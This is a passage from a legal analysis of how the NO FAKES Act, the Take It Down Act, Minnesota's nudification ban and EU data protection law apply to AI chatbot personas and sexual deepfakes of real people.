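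What counts as public is less clear when strangers use a persona separately. Anyone can see the portrait on its page. A picture generated during a chat may reach only one user, so the platform could argue that it never made the picture public. Ilse could reply that the platform offered such pictures to anyone who opened a chat. US copyright law can treat a transmission as public even if people receive it in different places at different times, but the bill has no equivalent definition.

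The other form of liability applies to anyone who offers the public a product or service "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". It also applies if the product or service has little other commercial purpose, or if the provider promotes it for that use.

The words "specifically identified" make this provision clearer than the similar one in Tennessee's ELVIS Act. A service that can clone any voice is not designed to clone Ilse's. The bill also protects the makers of such general tools from liability when other people use them to make replicas public. The voice company and the provider of the persona's language model would therefore probably not be liable.

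But the persona itself might be a product or service. It has its own name, page and audience, and if it speaks in a cloned voice, it exists to produce replicas of one woman. The bill's removal rules give Ilse some support. They require a platform to take down a "product or service specifically identified in a notice", which suggests a product can be one item on a larger site.

The platform could answer that a persona is just a set of instructions and an audio clip, and that the real product is the site, which hosts millions of invented characters. This argument is stronger for a persona that mostly types and occasionally sends a picture, because such a persona is primarily designed for conversation. If the persona always speaks in Ilse's voice, she has the better argument. If she won on this point, she would only need to show that the persona was public, without proving that any particular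 reply was.

### What the site has to know

The persona creator is liable only if he knows that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out. Ilse's fan knows that she never agreed, which meets this requirement.

An online service generally cannot be liable for what users post until it receives a formal notice or a court order. The notice must identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the free-speech exclusions applies. Deliberately avoiding delivery of the notice or order does not protect the service.

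Chatbot sites don't fit neatly into the bill's main category of online service, which covers sites and apps that predominantly give the public access to "user uploaded material". Creators upload personas' names and pictures, but most of what people get from Character.AI is private, model-generated conversation.

A site that wanted to be in this category could point out that user-uploaded material includes anything placed on a service "at the direction of" a consumer. A user who asks for a picture has arguably directed the site to produce it. The June amendment gives this reading some support because it excludes material in video games that players have "generated or customized", which would be of little need if generated material never counted as user-uploaded.

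Still, a reply that a company's model sends to one person is hard to describe as a public upload. The more natural reading is that the category includes Instagram, even though it also hosts personas, but probably not a dedicated companion site.

The companion site could become an online service under the bill by registering an agent with the Copyright Office, but it might prefer not to. An unregistered site is liable only if it knows about the replica or deliberately avoids knowing, and it escapes liability if it removes the replica as soon as feasible. It also avoids the bill's largest fixed awards. But it loses the right to wait for a formal notice, so a convincing email from Ilse might be enough to give it knowledge.

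The bill also lets a claimant obtain a subpoena for a user's identity from a court clerk, but only against an online service. If the companion site stays unregistered, Ilse would lose that option and have to use slower existing methods to find the fan.

The notice rule could let companies wait for a notice even about replicas they made themselves. For cloud storage services and similar businesses, the rule applies only to material that a third party placed there, but the bill has no such limit for sites like Instagram and X. Under a literal reading, xAI could have waited for a notice about each picture that its own model, Grok, made and posted on X. Taylor Swift would also have had to notify Meta about a bot that a Meta employee built. A judge might resist that reading, but would have difficulty adding the limit because the drafters included it in the rule for other services.

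### Removing copies of a persona

An online service that receives a valid notice can avoid liability by removing the material as soon as feasible and taking reasonable steps to tell the sender and the uploader that it has done so. Registered services outside the main category, apart from search engines, also need a policy for closing the accounts of repeat violators.

Sites like Instagram must also remove later public uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the replica in the notice. A fingerprint is an identifier computed from a file, which lets software recognise other copies of it.

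Fingerprint matching would work if a second fan uploaded the same generated portrait of Ilse. If he typed the same prompt and got a new portrait, the file and its fingerprint would be different. The bill requires a fingerprint precise enough to make it "effectively certain" that different material won't match. A persona with her cloned voice produces new audio every time it replies, so the fingerprint of one conversation would not match the next.

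The duty also would not apply to the interview clip that the fan used to clone her voice, because the clip is a genuine recording, not a replica. Another user could upload it to build the same persona again. Drew Crecente had asked Character.AI to prevent anyone from reusing his daughter's name or likeness. The bill does not require such a block, and apart from the removal duties, it imposes no general obligation to look for replicas.

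EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) claims that platforms would essentially need filters that catch "anything that might be a digital replica". The Act's definition of a fingerprint doesn't support this claim, although a cautious company might install a broader filter than the Act requires.

The 2026 version added a counter-notice for users who think a removal was a mistake. Ilse's fan would have to sign it on paper in front of a notary, explain why the removal was wrong, provide his address and accept the authority of a federal court. Unless Ilse sued, the site could then restore the material after at least 14 days, but it would not have to. Many creators, especially teenagers, would probably give up.

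Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000. Failing to consider the relevant issues in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation, so Ilse's lawyers would risk that liability if they sent notices about every bot with her face without considering whether each was a parody.

### Parody labels and explicit replicas

Meta defended some of its celebrity chatbots by pointing to their parody labels. Under the bill, telling the public that a replica was unauthorised or made with AI is not a defence.

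Genuine parody would still be lawful, because the bill excludes replicas used in "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, as long as the use is consistent with the public interest. It also excludes news, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical portrayals, which can include some fiction. The biographical exclusion does not apply if the replica falsely makes the work seem authentic. A label could still be useful evidence that it does not, but less so if the persona then tells users it is the real singer.

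None of these exclusions applies when a replica depicts "sexually explicit conduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from federal child-pornography law, where it covers real or simulated sex acts and the lascivious display of a person's genitals or pubic area. A pornographic video of a senator would therefore lose the satire exclusion even if it made a political point. Its maker could still raise a First Amendment defense, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

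Many of the pictures in the Meta and Grok cases were milder than that. A picture of a star in a bathtub or a woman in a bikini would often fall outside the definition, so the company could at least argue that an exclusion applied. Explicit conversation is harder to classify. A sex scene performed in Ilse's cloned voice might count as simulated conduct. If the persona typed the same scene beside an ordinary portrait, the only replica would be the portrait, which is not explicit.

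### What Ilse could recover

A successful claimant receives her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the use, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum depends on who the defendant is and whether the claim concerns a work containing the replica or a tool for making replicas.

| Defendant | Per work | Per product or service |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
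| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Other company | $25,000 | $25,000 |

An online service that meets all the safe-harbour conditions owes nothing. The $25,000 figure applies to a service that tried in good faith to comply but was still liable.

If an online service with no working complaints system ignores Ilse's notice and leaves her generated portrait online, it could be liable for $5,000 per display. Its liability would reach the $750,000 cap after 150 displays, a number a popular persona could pass within minutes.

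The formula works badly for pictures that a model makes for one user at a time. Suppose a persona generates 40 pictures, each shown once, and a court treats each as a separate public work. A service that made no effort to comply would owe $5,000 per picture, or $200,000 in total, while one that tried to comply but failed would owe $25,000 per picture, or $1 million. The service that made no effort owes less for any picture displayed fewer than five times. A court could reduce the difference by counting each delivery as a copy, a transmission and a display, but that service would still owe only $15,000 per picture.

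The senators can hardly have intended this, since they seem to have had in mind a single song or video that reaches a large audience. Treating the persona as a product would avoid the problem. The careless service would owe $750,000 for the persona and the other would owe $25,000, however many pictures it had made.

The fan would owe $5,000 for the persona, or $5,000 for each work if the claim concerned the replicas. Ilse could also recover her legal fees if she won, and would have to pay his only if he won and the court found that she had sued in bad faith. California's section 3344 is riskier for claimants because the loser always pays the winner's fees. The bill also allows punitive damages for wilful violations, such as malicious ones.

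### A person who died in 2006

The bill's right survives death whether or not the person ever made money from their name or face. That would remove the commercial-value condition that is an obstacle for Jennifer Crecente's parents in Texas. The right normally lasts ten years after death, and the family can renew it for five years at a time, to a maximum of 70 years, if they can prove recent authorised public use.

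Jennifer died in February 2006, so the ten-year period would have ended in February 2016. Under the amended bill, the heirs of people who died at least ten years before enactment could register the right with the Copyright Office within 90 days of the law taking effect, which would happen 180 days after enactment. They would have to show authorised public use of the person's voice or visual likeness "in interstate or foreign commerce" during the two years before enactment.

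To show public use, Jennifer's parents might be able to rely on photographs of her published by the charities they founded, if the charities operate across state lines and a court accepts that as commerce. Using only her name would not count. A musician's family would have a much easier time, because the sale of a recording in which the musician is identifiable automatically counts as public use. Jennifer's parents' right could last until February 2076 if they registered and kept renewing, but they would have no right under the bill if they missed the deadline.

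The persona her father found used her real yearbook photograph, and press reports described no generated image or cloned voice, so registration would not have helped. The bill would matter only if someone later cloned her voice or generated new pictures of her.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters emphasise that the bill protects everyone. MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) lists the benefits they claim, including one national rule and a way for platforms to avoid liability by removing replicas promptly. Private people would benefit because they could use the bill without proving that anyone would pay to use their face. Because the bill counts as an intellectual-property law, Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under it in any state.

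The free-speech group FIRE considers this breadth a threat. Its article on the 2025 version, *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing a class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 version largely covers that case by exempting accredited nonprofit schools that act without a commercial purpose, along with their employees at work. A documentary maker who uses a realistic replica to fill a gap in archive footage gets no such exemption and could still lose the biographical exclusion if viewers thought the scene was real.

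In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) objects that the exclusions form a closed list and that "bona fide" and "public interest" are limits the First Amendment doesn't contain. In one worrying example he gives, Senator Peter Welch argued during the committee's debate that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman because the advertisement "was not satire". A supporter can reply that the First Amendment would still protect a lawful political advertisement and that the counter-notice lets a user cite any valid legal defence. Both replies are correct, but these protections mainly help people who can afford a lawyer.

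Inserra is less convincing when he warns that anyone in a photograph could shut down a program that animates photos. Such a program is not designed to imitate a specifically identified person, so the tool provision should not apply to it unless its maker advertises it for that purpose.

Technology companies mainly object that the bill would make them delete lawful material. NetChoice, a trade group, contrasts the $750,000 maximum with the $25,000 award for services that act in good faith. The pressure to delete is greater than that comparison suggests, because a service that removes everything it receives a notice about can usually expect to owe nothing. A service with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that something wasn't a replica. But that rule doesn't cover a service that recognised a replica and reasonably believed it was parody, which is often the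 harder judgement. The objection is therefore strongest for political satire. Companies would also remove some harmless personas, though losing a flirtatious imitation of a singer would do less harm to public debate.

*The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), from CCIA, another trade group, estimates the cost of compliance for a hypothetical start-up with 10 million user files and a million new ones each month. The start-up would pay $500,000 to fingerprint the existing files and then $1.14 million a year. The estimate was for the 2025 bill, and its largest assumptions are open to question. The 2026 text requires matching only for material uploaded after a notice, so the start-up might not need to fingerprint its old files. Nearly half of the annual cost comes from assuming that one in every 200 uploads leads to a complaint.

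CCIA also calculated that 1,334 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. Under the 2026 text, that could happen only if the service received notices about all of them, made no good-faith effort to comply, and displayed or copied each one at least 150 times. The bill now has a counter-notice procedure, so CCIA's complaint that it lacked one is out of date. NetChoice calls the new procedure unworkable, which is a fair criticism for ordinary users because it requires a trip to a notary.

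NetChoice is right that the bill would not create a single national rule. It preserves digital-replica claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025, and it lets states pass new laws about sexually explicit or election-related replicas. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the bill as pre-empting future state laws, which is more accurate than the "one national rule" slogan. Companies would still have to follow the older state laws, but Ilse could keep her claims in New York and Tennessee.

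Inserra also objects to the subpoenas. A clerk would issue one based on the claimant's notice and a sworn declaration, without a judge considering whether the claim had merit. That would help a woman who has only a stalker's username, but also a politician who wants to identify an anonymous critic. Requiring a judge to review the claim first would protect the critic and probably only delay the woman's subpoena.

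### Senator Cruz's objections

The committee vote was unanimous, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and that Alex Padilla, a Democrat, commented on the bill's obligations for platforms.

On 30 September 2026, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but allows any senator to block the bill. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he questioned whether the bill might restrict satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it the "most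 baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The Onion's written articles would be safe because they contain no replicas. Protection for a realistic satirical video would depend on the words "bona fide" and "public interest", so Cruz's concern has some basis in the bill's text. Many of Trump's posts might qualify as commentary or parody, but a convincing fake of an opponent saying something he never said might not. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, offered to work with Blackburn on it.

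As of early December 2026, the bill still appears to be on the Senate calendar. Its supporters could seek an ordinary vote, but that would take floor time and probably 60 votes to end debate. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

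## The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The NO FAKES Act is still pending in the Senate, but two laws already deal with sexual pictures of real people. The federal Take It Down Act punishes the person who publishes such a picture and requires platforms to remove it on request. Minnesota's law penalises the company whose tool made the picture, but a federal appeals court put the law on hold in October 2026.

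### The crime of publishing a fake

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It covers both authentic intimate pictures and "digital forgeries", which are computer-made or altered intimate pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. A picture is intimate if it shows someone's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or shows certain sexual acts. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026 therefore fall outside the act, even if they humiliated the people shown.

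When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery, that the victim did not consent, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the defendant intended to cause her psychological, financial or reputational harm, or actually caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime. Strangers made such threats to the professor whom James Florence stalked.

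This crime can be easier to prove than cyberstalking because actual harm is enough. If Ilse Marrow's fan posted a realistic nude of her and it distressed her, his affection for her would not be a defence.

An adult performer such as Vanniall may have less protection. Prosecutors must show that she had not "voluntarily exposed" what the picture depicts in a public or commercial setting, and a defendant could argue that she had already done so in her films. That would be a harsh reading, since she never agreed to the scene in the forgery, but the wording could support it.

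The crime applies to "any person" who publishes through an interactive computer service, a term that the Congressional Research Service says covers most online applications. In theory a company could be the defendant, but prosecutors would have to prove that it published the picture knowingly, which is difficult if its software made and posted the picture before any employee saw it.

### Removal within 48 hours

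Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to let people report intimate pictures and have had to remove those pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, give contact details, state in good faith that she did not consent, and provide enough information to find the picture. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". Removing identical copies would miss pictures that a chatbot generates anew for each user, as would fingerprint matching under the NO FAKES Act.

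The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The act does not let the person depicted sue a platform that ignores her request. It protects platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and it has no counter-notice process like the one in the NO FAKES Act. A platform that is unsure about a picture therefore has good reason to delete it.

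In May 2026, the FTC wrote to a dozen websites urging them to comply with the Take It Down Act. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gives a dedicated address where victims can report a platform that misses the removal deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform.

### Minnesota's rule for the owners of tools

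In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they trusted had used AI to make sexual pictures of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Another, Molly Kelley, says in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that the older laws deal with sharing such pictures, but that the harm begins with making them.

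The Minnesota Legislature passed *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* with only one vote against, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part that was not in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that identifiable person.

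Minnesota's ban uses the state criminal code's definition of an intimate part, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. This is much broader than the federal definition. The state's lawyers say the law covers a picture that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. The bikini picture that Grok made from a clothed photograph of Jane Doe would probably have qualified if the law had been in force and she had lived in Minnesota.

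Minnesota's ban applies even if the company did not know about the picture or intend it, and even if the person depicted consented. It exempts services that require the user to apply substantial technical or artistic skill to nudify a picture.

The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use", so a user who made ten pictures might cost the company $5 million. The money goes to services for crime victims. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law does not punish the user who asked for the picture.

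### A persona that sends pictures

Suppose the AI persona of the dental receptionist can send images, and a stranger asks it for a nude. The site's image model alters the photograph on her profile and sends him a realistic nude image, which nobody else sees.

It is hard to say who, if anyone, has committed the federal crime. The Take It Down Act doesn't define "publish". In defamation law, communicating a statement to one other person is enough, but a judge might hesitate to read a criminal statute so broadly. The stranger only received the picture, and the persona's creator and the company may not know the picture exists. If the creator had instructed the persona to send nudes of her to anyone who asked, prosecutors would have a better case against him. The stranger would be the obvious defendant if he later posted the picture elsewhere.

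The removal duty would rarely help the receptionist, because she can't report a picture she doesn't know about. Even if the stranger told her about it, the site might not be a "covered platform". The act covers services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and services that regularly make nonconsensual intimate pictures available. Instagram clearly belongs in the first group, but a companion site may not, for the same reason that it fits poorly into the NO FAKES Act's main category. An "uncensored" site that routinely sends such pictures might belong in the second group.

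Minnesota's law fits this persona far better. The site let a user nudify the receptionist's photograph, and the law applies even if nobody published the result. If the site rented its image model from another company, the attorney general could argue that both companies controlled a service that nudified the photograph. He would not need to wait for the receptionist to complain, because his staff could open the persona and ask for a picture themselves. The persona's creator would probably escape liability, even if he set it up for this purpose, because he controls a set of instructions rather than a service.

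The law might protect a celebrity less well. Its definition refers to "an original unaltered image or video", which fits a model that edits an uploaded photograph. If a model drew Ilse from a typed request and what it had learned in training, the company could argue that there was no original to compare. Ilse could point to any of her press photographs, and the word "generated" in the definition helps her case, but no court has decided the question.

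### A persona that only writes

If the persona sends no pictures but writes explicit messages as the receptionist, using her real name and workplace, neither law applies, because the Take It Down Act covers only "visual" depictions and Minnesota's law covers only an "image or video". An ordinary photograph on the persona's page would not change this, because it shows nothing intimate. The same messages in her cloned voice would also fall outside both laws.

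One reason is that these laws grew out of laws against "revenge porn", which legislators wrote with private photographs in mind. A realistic forgery does similar damage because people may take it as evidence of what someone's body looks like or what she did. Both laws therefore depend on realism, which doesn't work as a test for writing because a machine-generated sentence looks exactly like one the receptionist typed. A legislature would need a different test for text, such as whether the persona claims to be her.

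The other reason is free speech. As with the NO FAKES Act, a rule that covered text would also apply to novels and fan fiction, but legislators can restrict forged nudes without affecting most such writing.

The receptionist might still be able to rely on defamation or the cyberstalking law. If neither applies, she may have no remedy for sexual messages that she would find almost as distressing as a picture.

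### xAI's case against Minnesota

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the nudification law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts pictures according to their content and prohibits far too many of them. If a judge accepts that the law is content-based, Minnesota will have to show that no less restrictive rule would work as well.

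According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), xAI warned that a business whose users made 100,000 illegal pictures would owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every picture, but a company with good filters and many users still has reason to worry about a law that makes no allowance for its efforts. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearing house for child abuse material. Ellison's lawyers used similar figures against xAI, as proof of how much illegal material Grok could produce.

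Minnesota replies that its law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. This argument is weak because nobody can tell whether a company has broken the law without looking at what the picture shows. The state has a stronger argument when it asks whose speech is at stake. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. But xAI forbids its users to nudify real people and has sued one for doing so, which makes it an odd representative for users who want to do this.

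Section 230 has a surprisingly small role. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists only First Amendment theories. Minnesota's statute leaves Section 230's protections unchanged, so a company could still raise them if the state tried to fine it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that, in a separate case, a judge rejected a claim by Musk's X Corp. that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law on election deepfakes.

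The state's free-speech argument could help xAI under Section 230. To show that xAI isn't speaking, Ellison's lawyers quote the company's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create", which suggests that the pictures come from users rather than xAI.

The US Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the department's support in its headline.

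### Swimsuits, sumo wrestlers and general image editors

Some critics of nudification tools also object to Minnesota's ban. Masnick (2026) calls it "ridiculously overbroad" and points out in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that it could penalise a company because someone edited a photograph of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one, saying it did not balance free speech with the needs of victims.

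The state answers that the law doesn't restrict ordinary image editing, and that xAI admits it can switch off the offending feature selectively. xAI seems to have done something like this, since eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that Grok's image tools had changed for users in Minnesota by the time the judge considered the case. A general image editor can therefore keep operating under the law, although it may have to block some harmless requests to be safe.

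A swimwear shop could have more trouble if its website lets a customer upload a photograph and see herself in a bikini, because the result might show an intimate part that the original did not. The state says that a consenting adult who wants a nude picture can simply take one, but that doesn't help a customer who wants to see how a swimsuit would look before she buys it.

xAI's example of satire is a picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The state replies that the law exempts parody because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But the statute's test is whether people would believe that the *intimate part* belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene. A viewer could know that Pritzker never wrestled Christie and still assume that the bare chest was a fair likeness. The state also suggests making such satire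 in Photoshop, which at least requires some skill, though it now has AI features that respond to typed requests.

Minnesota's best argument is that the Take It Down Act can help only after somebody has published a picture and the victim has found it. More than half of victims don't know who made theirs, according to testimony the state cites. Ellison's lawyers compare relying on such laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. That justifies a rule about tools, but it doesn't explain why the rule has no limits based on consent or knowledge. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, partly because that law had such limits, and Masnick thinks the legislature should have followed that example. An exception for consenting adults would address much of the criticism and take little protection away from victims.

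### The rulings so far

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, has not decided whether the law is constitutional. On 31 July he refused to block it before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. Frank (2026), in *Order*, wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

Judge Frank again refused to block the law on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". He also called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, Miller reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

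The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed and granted the injunction xAI wanted on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually grant such an injunction only if they think the party requesting it has a reasonable chance of winning, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But nobody outside the court can say which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges.

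The pause may also be narrow. xAI had asked Frank to protect only xAI from state enforcement of the law, so Ellison might still be able to pursue other companies. Because xAI sued only the attorney general, the order may not stop a woman in Minnesota from bringing her own claim.

The law was in force for two months before the pause. Ellison said in August that the state was enforcing it, but no fine appears to have become public. That month FOX 9 asked Grok to nudify a test photograph, and Grok refused. The reporters easily found other sites that still produced nude pictures and a video. One test is weak evidence, but it suggests that Minnesota may have trouble finding or fining small sites that ignore the law.

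### California and the DEFIANCE Act

California requires more proof of fault. Its civil law already let people sue anyone who disclosed a sexual deepfake of them knowing they had not consented. In 2025 the state extended liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids this conduct. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* lists California and Texas among the states with laws aimed at the operators of nudification services.

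The change matters most to suppliers. A company that rents an image model to thousands of customers would not be liable in California just because one of them ran a persona site that made nudes of the receptionist. It would be much more likely to be liable if she sent it proof and it kept supplying the site. Minnesota's law could make the supplier liable for the first picture. California's approach is fairer to a careful company, but it leaves the receptionist without a claim against the supplier for anything that happened before she found out.

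The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let people depicted in sexual forgeries sue the individuals responsible, which the Take It Down Act doesn't do. The Senate passed it without opposition in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, but it does not appear to have become law. A successful claimant could recover $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill would cover people who solicit or disclose a forgery, and those who knowingly produce one in order to disclose it. The stranger who asked the receptionist's persona for a nude might therefore be liable even if he never showed it to anyone, provided he knew, or recklessly ignored, that she was a real woman who had not consented. If he had asked for an explicit message instead, she would have no claim under the bill.

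## The Russmedia ruling and European law

The American laws on sexual deepfakes would do little for the dental receptionist if a persona impersonating her only wrote messages. European data protection law covers text as well as pictures, and even a false sentence about a woman's sex life can count as her personal data. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, relied on that law to hold a website responsible for an anonymous user's post.

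### A false advertisement in Romania

On 1 August 2018, an unknown person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia Digital. It presented a real woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs of her, all without her consent. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint. By then other websites had copied it, and their copies stayed online.

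The woman sued in the city of Cluj, and the first court awarded her €7,000. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a second court ruled for Russmedia because the company had merely hosted the advertisement. She appealed, and a third court asked the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most of its duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the CJEU first held that the advertisement contained "sensitive data", even though the information was false. Sensitive data includes information about a person's sex life, and publishing it usually requires that person's explicit consent.

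The anonymous user was a controller, and the judges decided that Russmedia was one too, even though it had not written the advertisement and did not know it was false. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, modify and pass on whatever users posted. The judges added that a site that organises and presents advertisements helps determine how the personal data in them is used. Russmedia had also made it easier to publish people's data without their consent by accepting anonymous advertisements.

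As a controller, the operator of a site like Russmedia's must check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. If an advertisement contains such data, the operator must verify whether the user posting it is the person it describes. If the user is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish it unless the user can show that the person described explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies.

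The site must also try to prevent other websites from copying such advertisements, but it can still show that its precautions were adequate even if somebody copied them. The judges left the Romanian court to decide whether Russmedia had done enough.

Russmedia's last defence was the hosting exemption in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which protected a service from liability for users' material if the service did not know it was illegal. The judges held that a controller can't use this exemption to excuse a breach of the GDPR, partly because the directive excluded questions covered by data protection law.

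The court noted that joint controllers do not always bear equal responsibility. But under the GDPR, each controller responsible for the harm is liable to the victim for all of it, and can then recover a share from the others. The company therefore bears the risk that nobody can find the user or that the user has no money.

### A persona of a woman in Cluj

Suppose the dental receptionist lives in Cluj, and a stranger makes a public persona with her name, her photograph and a greeting that offers to meet men after work. Like the advertisement, the greeting implies something false about her sex life. The persona site publishes the page for its own profit, lists it in a category and lets the creator stay anonymous. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the site would be a joint controller of that page and should have checked who the creator was.

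The site would have even more influence over the persona's replies, because the site's model generates them. If the site rents the model from another company, that company might be only a "processor", which handles data on the site's behalf and has fewer duties.

To check identities, a persona site would need software to pick out sexual personas that seem to depict real people, and would then have to ask each creator to prove that they are the person depicted or have that person's consent. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether such duties are proportionate and feasible for small businesses and for platforms with very many advertisements. Character.AI, with its millions of personas, would face the same problem.

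A persona site could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. According to an analysis on LexBlog, the judgment depends on several specific facts, and the judges derived detailed duties from general principles. The advertisement also looked like a genuine offer, while visitors to a persona site generally expect fiction. On this view, a flirtatious "Ilse Marrow" persona reveals no more about the singer's sex life than a novel would. The GDPR also requires EU countries to make exceptions for artistic and literary expression where necessary, and a court might apply one to a celebrity persona.

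The fiction argument is much weaker for the receptionist, because a reader who sees her real name, face and town on the page can't tell which other details the creator invented.

The duties in the ruling also depend on publication. The judges stressed that anyone on the internet could see and copy the advertisement, which isn't true of a persona that only its creator can open. A site also can't verify consent to a particular reply in advance, because the model hasn't generated it yet.

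Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that many other services have broad terms, allow anonymous posts and earn advertising revenue from users' content. She thinks it is unclear how many of these features a site needs to count as a controller, although the judges seem to treat them as alternatives. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* adds that the ruling combines established principles and introduces no fundamentally new ones, which makes it harder to confine to classified advertisements.

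The Russmedia reasoning therefore probably extends to a public page that sexualises an identifiable private person. It is doubtful that it covers an obvious celebrity parody, and the argument for applying it to a persona kept private is weak. No court appears to have applied it to any of these cases. It would not help the families of Jennifer Crecente or Molly Russell, because the GDPR does not protect the dead.

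### Who provides a generated reply

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, took over the hosting exemption from the e-Commerce Directive. Under it, a host is not liable for illegal material it stores for a user if it doesn't know about the material, or if it removes the material promptly once it finds out.

Every host must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal material. A notice gives the host knowledge if it would let a careful company recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then tell the sender what it decided, and must normally give the user who posted the material reasons for any removal. Unlike Section 230 immunity, this protection could be lost if a persona site ignored a clear notice from the receptionist. She would still have to prove that the persona broke another law, such as a national law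 on reputation.

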